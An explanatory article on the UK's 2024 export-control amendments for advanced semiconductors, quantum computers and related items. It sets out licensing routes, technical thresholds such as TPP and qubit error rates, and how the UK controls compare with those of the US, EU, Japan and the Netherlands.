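# The UK Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024 on semiconductor and quantum technologies

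## What the 2024 Regulations are and how they make an export licensable

*The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (SI 2024/346; "the 2024 Regulations") are UK secondary legislation, which is law made by a minister under powers from an Act of Parliament. Since they came into force on 1 April 2024, exporters have needed a licence to send certain advanced technologies from Great Britain to any country: certain high-performance chips and tools for making and inspecting them, quantum computers, the refrigerators that cool quantum hardware, isotopically pure silicon and germanium, and some metal 3D printers. Northern Ireland now follows slightly different rules. Nusrat Ghani, Minister of State at the Department for Business and Trade, signed the Regulations on 7 March 2024, and the government laid them before Parliament on 11 March.

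The 2024 Regulations amended the Export Control Order 2008 (the 2008 Order), the main UK instrument on strategic exports. They are often mistakenly called an "Order".

The Regulations created three control entries: PL9013 for electronics, PL9014 for computers and PL9015 for materials processing. A control entry is a numbered line in a control list that describes an item by its technical parameters. On 16 December 2025 the government deleted all three and moved their contents to a different UK list under new numbers. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), which runs UK export licensing for three government departments, pairs the old numbers with the new in a table in its notice to exporters *NTE 2025/30* (2025). The controls remain in substance, so an exporter of an item once listed under PL9013 still needs a licence, even though that number no longer appears in current lists.

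All of these are dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civil and military uses. A refrigerator that cools a university's experimental quantum processor could do the same job in a weapons laboratory. HM Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives aluminium alloys, bearings and lasers as more ordinary examples. An outright ban would block a great deal of harmless trade, so governments usually require a licence instead, which lets officials look at who is buying and why.

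### The Act, the Order and the assimilated Regulation

The Export Control Act 2002 lets the Secretary of State restrict only goods that fall within categories in its Schedule, one of which is goods capable of having a "relevant consequence". According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the term includes an adverse effect on the national security of the UK, of its dependencies or of a friendly state. Ministers need to show only that such an effect could follow, not that anyone has misused a British quantum computer. The Department determined that the new items met this test, but the memorandum does not give reasons for each item.

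The 2008 Order was made under the Act. Its Schedule 2 lists military goods, and its Schedule 3 lists dual-use items that the UK controls by its own decision. The 2024 Regulations add the three new entries to Schedule 3.

Most dual-use items are listed outside Schedule 3, in Annex I of Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009, an EU regulation that stayed in the law of Great Britain after Brexit and is now called the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation. Annex I mostly reproduces lists agreed by international regimes. The main regime for chips and computers is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use items to control. Other regimes cover nuclear supplies, missile technology, and chemical and biological materials. Each member of a regime writes the agreed lists into its own law. UK ministers can use Schedule 3 to control items that the regimes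 have not agreed to list. In early 2024, Wassenaar had not agreed to list the technologies in the 2024 Regulations.

The 2008 Order extends to the whole UK, but the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation extends only to England, Wales and Scotland. In Northern Ireland, EU dual-use law continues to apply under the Windsor Framework, the UK–EU agreement on Northern Ireland's trading arrangements after Brexit. Since 2021 that law has been Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which replaced the EU's 2009 regulation.

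In 2024, a single amendment to Schedule 3 applied the controls in both Great Britain and Northern Ireland. Since December 2025, this has required two laws. Great Britain now applies the controls through Annex I, where they carry "500 series" numbers (the last three digits begin with a 5). Northern Ireland applies the EU's own list. The British change was meant to match the EU's 2025 changes to that list, which ECJU dates to 15 November 2025. For about a month, until the Schedule 3 entries were removed, exporters in Northern Ireland had to check both Schedule 3 and the EU list. The government wanted to "avoid regulatory divergence between Great Britain and Northern Ireland", according to the 2025 explanatory memorandum quoted in *EU and UK Update Their Respective Dual-Use Export Control Lists* by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

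For everyday use, the government publishes the military and dual-use lists in one document, the *Strategic Export Control Lists* (2025). It carries a caution that it is for information only and has no force in law.

### Routine updates in the same instrument

The three new entries fill a little over half of the instrument's 23 pages, and the rest updates and corrects existing controls. Regulation 2 edits the military list in Schedule 2 to follow Wassenaar's munitions list, and Regulation 3 makes dozens of changes to Annex I to follow what Wassenaar and three other regimes had agreed by December 2023. For instance, the 2024 Regulations add the toxin neosaxitoxin and the chemical dipropylamine, and revise the exemptions for commercial encryption products. In many entries, they replace "better" with "less (better)" where a smaller number means higher performance. They also correct an error in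 a 2023 instrument, so the government sent the printed text free of charge to known recipients of that instrument.

Most of the instrument's individual amendments are Wassenaar updates, which the UK had committed to adopt as a participating state. The PL entries have a different origin. ECJU's *NTE 2024/04* (2024) distinguishes the two, describing the Annex I changes as "routine technical updates" and the Schedule 3 changes as new controls that the UK and a number of like-minded countries had committed to implement.

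Entry 3C001 in Annex I already covered certain layered semiconductor materials. The Regulations amended it to exclude anything specified in the new entry PL9013.b, which is on a separate list. Without this exclusion, the same wafer could have fallen under both lists, and at that time an open licence for one list did not necessarily cover the other.

### What "prohibited to any destination" means

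Each of the three entries says that the export or "transfer by electronic means" of the items listed below it "is prohibited to any destination". The prohibition holds unless the exporter has a licence, so in practice it is a worldwide licence requirement rather than an embargo. The entries do not exempt allies, so a chip that meets the parameters needs a licence for France or the United States just as it does for China. The destination does affect which kind of licence the exporter can use and how hard it is to get.

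Exporters in Great Britain still need a licence after the move to Annex I, because products on that list require one too. Exporters in Northern Ireland gained one large exception, because EU dual-use law does not require a licence for goods sent from there to an EU member state.

The reference to electronic transfer matters as much as the reference to goods, because much of what the entries cover is software or "technology", which in export control law means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item. One sub-entry covers technology for making chips with gate-all-around field-effect transistors (GAAFETs), the structure used in the most advanced processors. Under a note to the entry, this includes "process recipes", the conditions and parameters for a particular manufacturing step. An engineer in Cambridge who emails such a recipe to a colleague in California has made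 an export. Reading it out over the phone can also count, since open licences for dual-use items refer to export of technology "by telephone, fax or other electronic media".

Items that are not on any control list may still need a licence because of what the buyer might do with them. These rules, called end-use or "catch-all" controls, come from Article 4 of the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation (Article 4 of the EU Regulation for Northern Ireland), and several articles of the 2008 Order extend them. They cover weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, and military end-uses in embargoed destinations. Broadly, an exporter must apply for a licence if the government informs it that the items are or may be for such a use, if it knows this, or if it has grounds to suspect it and has not ruled the suspicion out by reasonable enquiries. Sanctions law now has parallel controls,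 and Akin Gump's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* gives their starting date as 13 May 2026.

Before April 2024, the UK could generally stop a shipment of the newly listed items only by using end-use controls. The Department for Business and Trade argued that listing the items would give exporters more clarity and make it easier to predict when they need a licence. This seems right, because an end-use control depends on what a seller knows or suspects about a customer, whereas a control entry depends on properties that an engineer can measure. However, listing also means that harmless sales need a licence.

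### The routes to permission

Article 26(4) of the 2008 Order, as substituted by *The Export Control (Amendment) (EU Exit) Regulations 2022*, lets the Secretary of State grant authorisations under both the British and the EU dual-use regulations. One office can therefore license exports from both Manchester and Belfast. Most exporters of the 2024 items will use one of two kinds of licence.

The lighter kind is the open general export licence (OGEL), a published licence that any registered exporter may use for the items and destinations it names. Exporters register online and can generally start shipping straight afterwards, without an official examining each sale first. According to ECJU's *Open general export licences (OGELs)*, users must keep records, report annually on their use of the licence, put its reference on shipping documents and accept visits from compliance officers. An exporter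 who cannot meet the terms must apply for an individual licence.

The exporter usually needs a standard individual export licence (SIEL), which ECJU grants on application for stated goods to a stated recipient. An open individual licence is available for repeated shipments by one exporter. The applicant says who will use the goods and for what, and supplies enough technical detail for ECJU's experts to decide whether a control entry covers them. According to HM Government, officials at the Department for Business and Trade then triage the application, technical staff check the classification, and a Licensing Intelligence Team carries out additional checks. After that, the file goes to the advisory departments, mainly the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the Ministry of Defence.

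Those two departments assess each case against the Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, the government's tests for whether an export should go ahead. The Foreign Office considers, among other things, whether the export complies with the UK's international obligations and sanctions, whether the buyer might use it for internal repression or serious violations of humanitarian law, and whether someone might divert it to an undesirable user. The Ministry of Defence considers the risk that someone will use the export against British or allied forces. For a quantum refrigerator or a chip-etching machine, the risks of diversion and military use probably decide the outcome.

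If an adviser recommends refusal, the departments meet. The Secretary of State for Business and Trade makes the decision. A refused applicant may appeal.

Exporting without the correct licence is a criminal offence. The penalties ECJU lists include loss of licences, seizure of the goods, a "compound penalty" fine and imprisonment for up to ten years. HM Revenue and Customs investigates, and public prosecutors decide whether to bring a case.

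### The open licences of 2024 and 2026

The new prohibition and a revised general licence covering much of it took effect on 1 April 2024. On 26 March, ECJU announced in *NTE 2024/05* (2024) that it had added PL9013, PL9014 and PL9015 to the existing OGEL for exports of dual-use items to EU member states.

Its title had become misleading by then. The earlier version covered only Annex I items, and only for the EU, Iceland and the Channel Islands. The law firm MoFo explains in *UK Issues General Licence for Exports of Semiconductor and Other Emerging Technologies* that, for the new entries, the revised version added the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. A company selling a controlled amplifier to the United States therefore had to register, keep records and quote a reference number, but did not have to wait for approval. This OGEL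 did not cover sales to South Korea or Singapore.

ECJU filled that gap on 25 June 2026 with a new licence, the *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026). It combines the EU-states OGEL with General Export Authorisation No 001 (GEA001), a general licence inherited from EU law. Baker McKenzie's 2026 summary lists the new destinations as South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, in *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*, calls the change export facilitation rather than a relaxation of controls, because the control lists did not change. For a British firm with a Korean customer, however, replacing a case-by-case assessment with an online registration is a real loosening.

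Whether the new licence covers the 500 series depends on its exclusions. For exports from Great Britain, it authorises everything in Annex I except three groups of items:

- entry 0C003, which covers heavy water and other deuterium compounds;
- whatever appears in Annex IIg of the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation, a separate list of exclusions (for exports from Northern Ireland, Section I of Annex II of the EU Regulation takes its place);
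- for the new destinations and the Crown Dependencies, ten further entries, among them protective masks, body armour and software for hacking into computers.

None of those ten entries is in the 500 series, and no 500 series entry appears elsewhere in the licence text. That leaves Annex IIg, which an exporter has to check in the version in force on the day.

The older licences are being phased out. A further set of amending regulations (SI 2026/1150), due to come into force on 1 December 2026, will revoke GEA001 in Great Britain. ECJU is also withdrawing the EU-states OGEL. Existing users of either licence may continue to use it until 1 April 2027, according to *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), as reposted by the website Mr. Sanctions.

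### One refrigerator, four destinations

Suppose that in late 2026 a manufacturer in England has four orders for the same model of cryogenic refrigerator, which is powerful enough to fall under entry 3A504 (numbered PL9013.a.6 until December 2025). The buyers are in the Netherlands, South Korea, India and China. The manufacturer has no reason to suspect any of them of a prohibited end-use.

The manufacturer can ship the Dutch order under the June 2026 OGEL, as long as Annex IIg does not exclude 3A504. It registers on SPIRE, ECJU's online licensing system, and enters the licence reference in the customs declaration. A note on the export documents must identify the licence, and the manufacturer must keep the records for at least four years from the end of the calendar year of shipment. If the factory were in Northern Ireland, this order would not need a licence.

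The same OGEL covers the Korean order on the same terms, because 3A504 is not among the ten entries it excludes for South Korea. A year earlier, neither of the two licences it combines would have covered exports to South Korea, so the manufacturer would normally have had to apply for a SIEL.

The June 2026 licence does not cover India. ECJU maintains a separate OGEL for dual-use items to India, and according to *NTE 2025/33* (2025) a revised version came into force on the day the 500 series took effect. If that licence's item schedule includes 3A504, the manufacturer may register and ship; otherwise the order needs a SIEL. The texts also change often. ECJU's index of *Notices to exporters* lists an expansion of military and dual-use OGELs on 14 October 2026, so a check of the India licence made a month ago may be out of date.

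To export the machine to China, the manufacturer needs an individual licence, in practice a SIEL. The application must name the end user and the intended use, and the advisory departments will weigh the risk that the machine ends up in a military programme. They may recommend refusal even if the buyer is a civilian laboratory. Sending the machine through Rotterdam would not avoid the need for this licence. The June 2026 OGEL does not apply if the exporter knows that the goods will go on, without processing, to a country outside its list, unless another valid licence would allow their export to the final destination.

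## What the controls cover and where the thresholds lie

Whether an exporter needs any of these licences depends on measurements. A product that misses a required figure is outside the control entry, however advanced it is in other ways. *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* set the figures that applied from April 2024. The current figures are in the December 2025 edition of the UK government's consolidated list, the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025). Bracketed numbers below are the 500 series numbers from the Export Control Joint Unit's table.

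### Advanced chips (3A501.a.16)

Training a large AI model means multiplying big grids of numbers on thousands of chips at once, so what matters most is how fast each chip does arithmetic and exchanges data with the others. The 2024 entry, PL9013.a.4, set a threshold for each. A chip needed a licence if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more and could move at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, counting both directions but not traffic with its working memory.

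TPP combines speed with precision:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds comparable. The Regulations give the example of a chip with two processors, each capable of 200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400, which is above the threshold. An exporter uses the highest figures that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, but leaves out any gain from "sparsity", a technique that speeds up a calculation by skipping zeros.

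Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, a chip from 2020, lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 4,992. The 2024 entry does not cover the A100 because this TPP is too low, although its links to other chips are fast enough, at 600 gigabytes a second over NVLink (Nvidia's own connection between processors) and another 64 over the standard PCIe connection. The H100, from 2022, reaches about 989 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 15,824, and its links carry 1,028 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence from the day the controls took effect. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit speed but a slower NVLink of 400 gigabytes a second. With PCIe, its links total 528 gigabytes a second, which was too slow for the 2024 entry to cover it, even though its TPP was more than two and a half times the threshold.

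Read literally, the 2024 entry did cover the A100, because a note in the text defined bit length as the highest bit length of any input or output of the operation. The A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers but can add up the products as 32-bit numbers, and at 32 bits the same 312 trillion operations give a TPP of 9,984.

### The amendment of May 2025

*The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (SI 2025/532) came into force on 20 May 2025 and rewrote the chip entry. The new wording, which appears in the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), kept the threshold of 6,000 but dropped the transfer-rate test. It also redefined TPP:

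TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

"MacTOPS" means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length now means the length of the longest input to the multiplication, so the 32-bit running total no longer affects the result. The A100 performs 156 trillion of these steps per second at 16 bits, which again gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

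The new worked example contains an arithmetic error that leaves some doubt about whether the A100 is controlled. According to the example, a chip can meet the threshold of 6,000 with 750 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The first figure is correct, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800, so the second should be 375. The drafters probably adapted a US rule, whose threshold is 4,800, and updated only half of the example. The December 2025 list repeats the error. The A100's 312 trillion operations fall between 300 and 375. The threshold and the formula should outweigh an illustration, so the A100 is probably outside the entry, but anyone exporting A100s in quantity would be wise to ask ECJU first.

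The table applies both versions of the test to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published figures and, for the A100, the usual 16-bit reading.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (gigabytes a second) | April 2024 test | Test since 20 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | No licence | No licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 528 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 (server module) | 15,824 | 1,028 | Licence | Licence |
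| GeForce RTX 5090 | 6,704 | about 130 | No licence | Licence |
| Rubin (2026) | 140,000 | over 3,600 | Licence | Licence |

Rubin's TPP, calculated from the 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second that Nvidia quotes for training, is more than 23 times the threshold. More surprisingly, the RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, also exceeds the threshold. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, and half of that, multiplied by four, gives a TPP of 6,704. The entry has no exemption for consumer products.

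The Export Control Joint Unit described this amendment in two ways. In March, its *NTE 2025/06* (2025) linked the amendment to chips "most suitable for AI training". In May, the UK government's *NTE 2025/13* (2025) listed it among "administrative amendments". The new definition of bit length tidies up an awkward text, but removing the transfer-rate test was a substantive change. A British reseller could export an H800 without a licence on 19 May, unless an end-use control applied, but needed one the next day.

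The amendment also narrowed the entry to digital processing units, so a purely analogue AI chip is now outside it at any speed. The 2024 version covered analogue processors, including designs that compute with light or with memristors (components whose resistance stores a value). Their TPP was their speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by eight.

A separate entry (4A507) covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain at least one controlled chip. A server with a single H100 therefore needs a licence, as does the chip itself. On the wording alone, a gaming PC with an RTX 5090 needs one too.

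### Quantum computers (4A506)

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. The entry counts physical qubits, which are single two-level quantum systems without error correction. To count, they must be "fully controlled", "connected" and "working". "Connected" means that the machine can perform a two-qubit operation between any pair, though not necessarily directly. Two 60-qubit processors in one cabinet with no quantum link between them would therefore count as separate machines.

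The other measure is C-NOT error, the average error rate of the controlled-NOT gate, which flips one qubit depending on the state of another. The full scale follows.

| Physical qubits | Licence needed if C-NOT error is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.0001 or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.001 or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.002 or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.003 or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.004 or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.005 or less |
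| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.006 or less |
| 2,000 or more | any value |

The scale is stricter about large, error-prone machines than about small, accurate ones. The best explanation is error correction, which combines many physical qubits into one more reliable "logical" qubit. A large machine has enough spare qubits to compensate for mediocre gates this way, while a small machine has to rely on the accuracy of each operation.

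A common estimate for the surface code, a leading method of error correction, shows the trade-off between the number of qubits and their accuracy. A logical qubit of "distance" *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits. If *p* is the physical error rate, the logical error rate in each round of correction is roughly 0.1 × (100*p*)^((*d*+1)/2). A machine with 97 qubits can support one logical qubit of distance 7. If its physical error rate is 0.001, the logical error rate is about 0.00001, a hundredfold improvement. If its physical error rate is 0.006, the logical rate is about 0.013, which is worse than the physical rate. But a machine with 1,921 qubits can reach distance 31, where a physical error rate of 0.006 gives a logical rate of about 0.00003, similar to that of the small, accurate machine. This explains why the error threshold loosens as the number of qubits rises, but not the exact steps,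 whose origin is disputed.

The entry excludes annealing machines. These let a set of qubits settle towards a low-energy state that represents a good answer to an optimisation problem, such as a delivery schedule, instead of running a program as a sequence of gates. The Regulations give no reason for the exclusion, but two are plausible. A commercial annealer performs no C-NOT gates, so most of the scale could not apply to it, and it cannot run Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for breaking widely used forms of encryption. Without the exclusion, D-Wave's Advantage2, released in 2025 with more than 4,400 qubits, would be far above the 2,000-qubit threshold.

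Two leading gate-based machines also fall narrowly outside the controls. Quantinuum launched Helios in November 2025 with 98 qubits and reported a two-qubit error of 0.00079. This is nearly eight times the limit for the 34–99 qubit band, so Helios does not need a licence. With two more qubits and the same accuracy, it would fall into the next band, where the limit is 0.001, and would need one. Google's Willow chip is already in that band, with 105 qubits, but in October 2025 Google reported a two-qubit gate fidelity of 99.88%. That is an error of 0.0012, so Willow does not need a licence either. Both companies' figures are for the gates that their hardware performs directly. Building a C-NOT from these adds a little more error but does not change either result.

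The entry also covers qubit chips and ion traps (4A506.b), and the equipment that controls and measures qubits (4A506.c), but only if they are specially designed for a machine that meets the thresholds. It therefore excludes a control unit built solely for the current Helios but covers one designed for a 150-qubit successor with the same accuracy.

### Cooling, reading and making qubits

Superconducting qubits work at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, a temperature that dilution refrigerators reach by mixing two isotopes of helium. Entry 3A504 covers cooling systems that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours. Bluefors, a Finnish manufacturer, rates its LD400 model at 400 microwatts and its XLD1000 at 1,000, so only the XLD1000 meets the cooling-power threshold. The entry separately covers two-stage pulse tube coolers that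 can hold a temperature below 4 kelvin and remove at least 1.5 watts at or below 4.2 kelvin. These coolers bring the system down to a few kelvin before the dilution stage takes over.

Most quantum processors need many cables running from the cold chamber to electronics at room temperature, and each cable lets in heat. One solution is cryogenic CMOS chips (3A501.a.15), which use ordinary transistor technology but can sit in the cold beside the qubits. The entry covers chips designed to operate at 4.5 kelvin or below. Parametric amplifiers (3A501.b.13) strengthen the faint microwave signals that reveal a qubit's state. They need a licence if their design allows operation below 1 kelvin at frequencies between 2 and 15 gigahertz and they add almost no noise (a noise figure below 0.015 decibels). Cryogenic wafer probers (3B504) test devices at 4.5 kelvin or below on wafers at least 100 millimetres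 across, so manufacturers can find faulty chips before packaging and cooling them one at a time.

Some designs store a qubit in the spin of an electron in silicon or germanium. Natural silicon contains nearly 5% silicon-29, whose nuclei behave like small magnets and disturb the qubit. Germanium-73 causes the same problem in germanium. Three entries cover silicon with less than 0.08% silicon-29 and germanium with less than 0.08% germanium-73. Entry 3C507 covers layers grown on a wafer, 3C508 covers the fluorides, hydrides and chlorides that manufacturers use to grow such layers, and 3C509 covers the bulk elements and their oxides.

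### Making and copying advanced chips

A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. In a GAAFET, the gate surrounds the channel on all sides, which reduces leakage when the transistor is very small. To make one, a manufacturer stacks alternate layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium, leaving thin sheets of silicon that the gate can wrap around. The control list (3B501.k) covers two kinds of dry etching tool. One suits this step because it removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. The other cuts in one direction, which is necessary for making deep, narrow holes. It needs a licence if it has a pulsed radio-frequency power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controllable heating or cooling elements.

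The entry for GAAFET know-how (3E505) has no performance threshold. It covers technology for developing or producing any chip with this structure, whether for a phone or a data centre, but not technology for qualifying or maintaining the manufacturing tools.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on a chip by reflecting very short-wavelength light off a patterned plate called a mask. The main dual-use list already covered masks for chips listed in one part of it. The 2024 Regulations also control EUV masks for other chips (3B501.l), so the mask for an ordinary phone processor now needs a licence even if the processor does not. In December 2025 the government added more chipmaking tools to match the EU list.

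A competitor or a foreign military can copy a chip by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each. The entry for scanning electron microscopes (3B503) covers microscopes suited to this, and a note to it mentions "chip design recovery". A microscope is controlled only if it meets seven conditions, including positioning the sample to within 30 nanometres, storing images of more than 200 million pixels and joining neighbouring images with an overlap of less than 50 nanometres. Microscopes designed to accept the industry's standard wafer carriers are exempt, which excludes the inspection microscopes on production lines. A related entry (3D507) covers software that aligns the images and converts them into a layout file or a circuit description.

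### Metal 3D printers and heat-resistant coatings

The main item in the former PL9015 is metal 3D printers (2B510), which build parts by melting metal with a laser, an electron beam or an electric arc. They can make complex parts for engines and missiles, but a hidden flaw can ruin a part under high stress. The entry therefore targets printers that correct themselves during the build. Exporting a printer requires a licence only if it works in inert gas or a vacuum, monitors the process through a camera or heat sensor that moves with the beam, and automatically changes its settings in response. A printer that only records the sensor data for later inspection is not covered.

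A smaller entry, 2E503, covers technology for coatings that protect certain ceramic composites from corrosion above 1,100°C. Jet engines use such composites in their hottest parts. The entry covers the know-how, not the coated parts.

### Exemptions and gaps

A process design kit is the software that a chip manufacturer gives its customers so that their designs will work in its factory. The 2024 Regulations exempted these kits completely from the new technology entries. Without that exemption, a British design firm might have needed a licence for routine work with an overseas factory. The December 2025 text narrows the exemption. For GAAFET technology, a kit is no longer exempt if it includes libraries (ready-made blocks of circuitry) for chips in 3A001 or 3A501. The general entry for electronics technology (3E001) has a similar rule but mentions only 3A001, so a kit for an older transistor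 type seems to remain exempt if it includes libraries for a high-TPP processor in 3A501 but none for anything in 3A001.

The technology entry in the quantum controls covers know-how for developing or producing qubit devices and control equipment, but not for complete quantum computers. The software entry has the same limit. A firm needs a licence to send a foreign partner the production details of a controlled qubit chip, but a document that explains only how to assemble purchased parts into a complete machine appears to fall outside both entries, even when the machine itself would need a licence.

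Neither the three 2024 entries nor the entries that replaced them mention AI models or their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Under these entries, an exporter needs a licence to send an H100 to Singapore, but not to send a model trained on it.

Remote access raises a related problem, because a customer abroad can use a controlled computer without receiving it. According to the UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), the need for a licence to store or share controlled information online depends on where the people are, not where the servers are. An engineer in Bristol can upload a GAAFET process recipe to a server in Ireland without a licence if only colleagues in the UK open it, but an employee who opens it on a business trip abroad needs one.

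Renting out time on a controlled AI server or quantum computer is probably not an export of the machine. A company abroad that trains a model on H100s in a London data centre receives results, but no chip and normally no controlled technology. Global Sanctions' *Export controls*, an online legal guide, supports this by analogy, noting that software offered as a cloud service is generally not an export if no executable software is transferred. The provider would still have to check sanctions and end-use controls, and would need a licence if the customer could also see controlled design or production information.

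## How the controls match those of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and the EU

Most of the thresholds in the 2024 Regulations also appear in the laws of other countries, often with identical figures. No treaty requires this. They match because the Wassenaar Arrangement, which would normally have agreed a common list, could not do so, and a group of its members went ahead without it.

### The deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement

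The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 participating states, including the UK, the United States, Japan, most EU members, Ukraine and Russia, but not China. In an ordinary year, technical experts discuss proposals to add, change or delete entries on the control list. The December plenary in Vienna adopts those that no state opposes, so a single objection can keep an item off the list.

Russia has used its veto in this way since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Another law firm, Pillsbury, describes progress as "effectively stalled" in *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, which is true of quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools but not of the list as a whole. The UK Government reports that the December 2025 plenary reached consensus on 40 recommended changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement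 Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* mentions updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors that no longer have military significance.

The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps its discussions confidential, so the public evidence for the veto comes from other governments and outside analysts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states, and the EU, work around the veto by adopting controls on items that members had proposed and discussed in Wassenaar. *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (WorldECR, 2024) covers officials' talks about a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, which began at a US–EU meeting in January 2024. But Russia was still a participating state at the end of 2025.

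### What governments have said about the group

The explanatory note to *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* attributes the new entries to the UK and "other like-minded countries", but does not name those countries or mention Russia. Akin Gump's *International Unilateral Export Controls* presumes that the government had the Wassenaar impasse in mind. Japan was more open about its 2023 rules on chipmaking tools. Its trade ministry said they would "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement", and the minister named the United States and the Netherlands among the countries Japan had consulted.

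In July 2024, New Scientist found that several countries had set identical qubit and error-rate limits in their restrictions on quantum computers. Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* names the UK, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada. New Scientist asked dozens of governments for the scientific basis of the limits and learned only that it was secret for national security reasons, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Multiple Nations Enact Mysterious Export Controls On Quantum Computers* (2024). A European Commission spokesperson told the magazine that EU members were free to adopt national measures, but this does not explain why the limits were identical. The simplest explanation is that each government copied a draft prepared for Wassenaar.

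Two months later the United States published some of the reasoning in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US controls on dual-use exports. The rule treats the number of qubits as a measure of engineering progress and the error rate as a measure of quality. It confirms that larger machines face looser error limits because of error correction. According to the rule, this effect levels off at an error rate of about 1% and around 2,000 qubits, which is where the scale drops its error test.

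The rule does not explain how the individual steps were chosen or why the scale begins at 34 qubits rather than 30 or 40. The smallest controlled machine would not outperform ordinary computers, because a full description of 34 qubits takes 2³⁴ complex numbers, or about 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, which fits in the memory of one large server. A 34-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.0001 would matter because its builder could probably scale it up. The Bureau makes a similar argument about small machines with very good qubits.

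The British government gave no reasons for individual items, so the American rule is the fullest public explanation of several other entries that the two countries share. For example, the Bureau chose the cooling limit based on refrigerators already on the market, since developers of large quantum computers tend to buy the most powerful ones and basic researchers the weakest. It also notes that sellers of isotopically pure silicon and germanium normally supply a certificate of purity, which makes the threshold easy to check.

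### Who acted when

Spain added quantum computers, etching tools, microscopes and GAAFET know-how to its national list in June 2023. France's quantum and chip controls applied from March 2024, and Canada's from mid-2024. The table gives the other main measures.

| Measure | Start | Main contents | Destinations that need a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rules | October 2022, revised November 2023 | AI chips, computers containing them, chipmaking tools | China at first, later other countries of concern |
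| Japan | 23 July 2023 | 23 types of chipmaking equipment and related items | All |
| Netherlands | 1 September 2023 | Lithography, deposition and epitaxy tools, EUV pellicles | All outside the EU |
| UK 2024 Regulations | 1 April 2024 | Quantum items, AI chips, etching tools, GAAFET know-how, metal 3D printers | All |
| US 900 series rule | 6 September 2024 | Much the same as the UK list, without AI chips | All, with an exception for partners |
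| EU 500 series | 15 November 2025 | Quantum items, chips, chipmaking tools, metal 3D printers | All outside the EU |

The UK controlled exports of quantum computers before the United States did, although American officials had proposed a control list entry for them in 2021. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, reported that coordination between agencies and worries about harming American companies by acting alone had delayed the entry. *The U.S. will impose new export controls on quantum computing* (Hawkins, 2024) described the eventual US rule as aligning the country with its allies.

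### The American 900 series and the British 500 series

The United States put most of the shared items in a new "900 series". It could not use 500-series numbers because its list already used them for firearms and spacecraft. When the EU and then Great Britain created their own series, most entries had the same final two digits as their US counterparts.

| Item | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
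| Quantum computers | 4A906 | 4A506 |
| Cryogenic cooling systems | 3A904 | 3A504 |
| Scanning electron microscopes | 3B903 | 3B503 |
| Isotopically pure silicon and germanium | 3C907 to 3C909 | 3C507 to 3C509 |
| GAAFET know-how | 3E905 | 3E505 |
| Metal 3D printers | 2B910 | 2B510 |
| Dry etching tools | 3B001.c.1 | 3B501.k |
| EUV masks | 3B001.q | 3B501.l |
| AI chips | 3A090 | 3A501.a.16 |

The quantum computer controls match in content as well as number. All eight bands of 4A906 have the same qubit counts and error limits as the UK's 2024 entry. Both entries also use the same definitions of "connected" and "working" and exclude annealing machines.

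The entries for GAAFET know-how differ more. The American entry excludes vertical designs such as 3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and laptops, whose cells also have gates wrapped around a channel. The UK's 2024 definition has no such exclusion. As worded, it could require a British engineer to get a licence before sending abroad instructions for making flash memory that the American entry does not cover.

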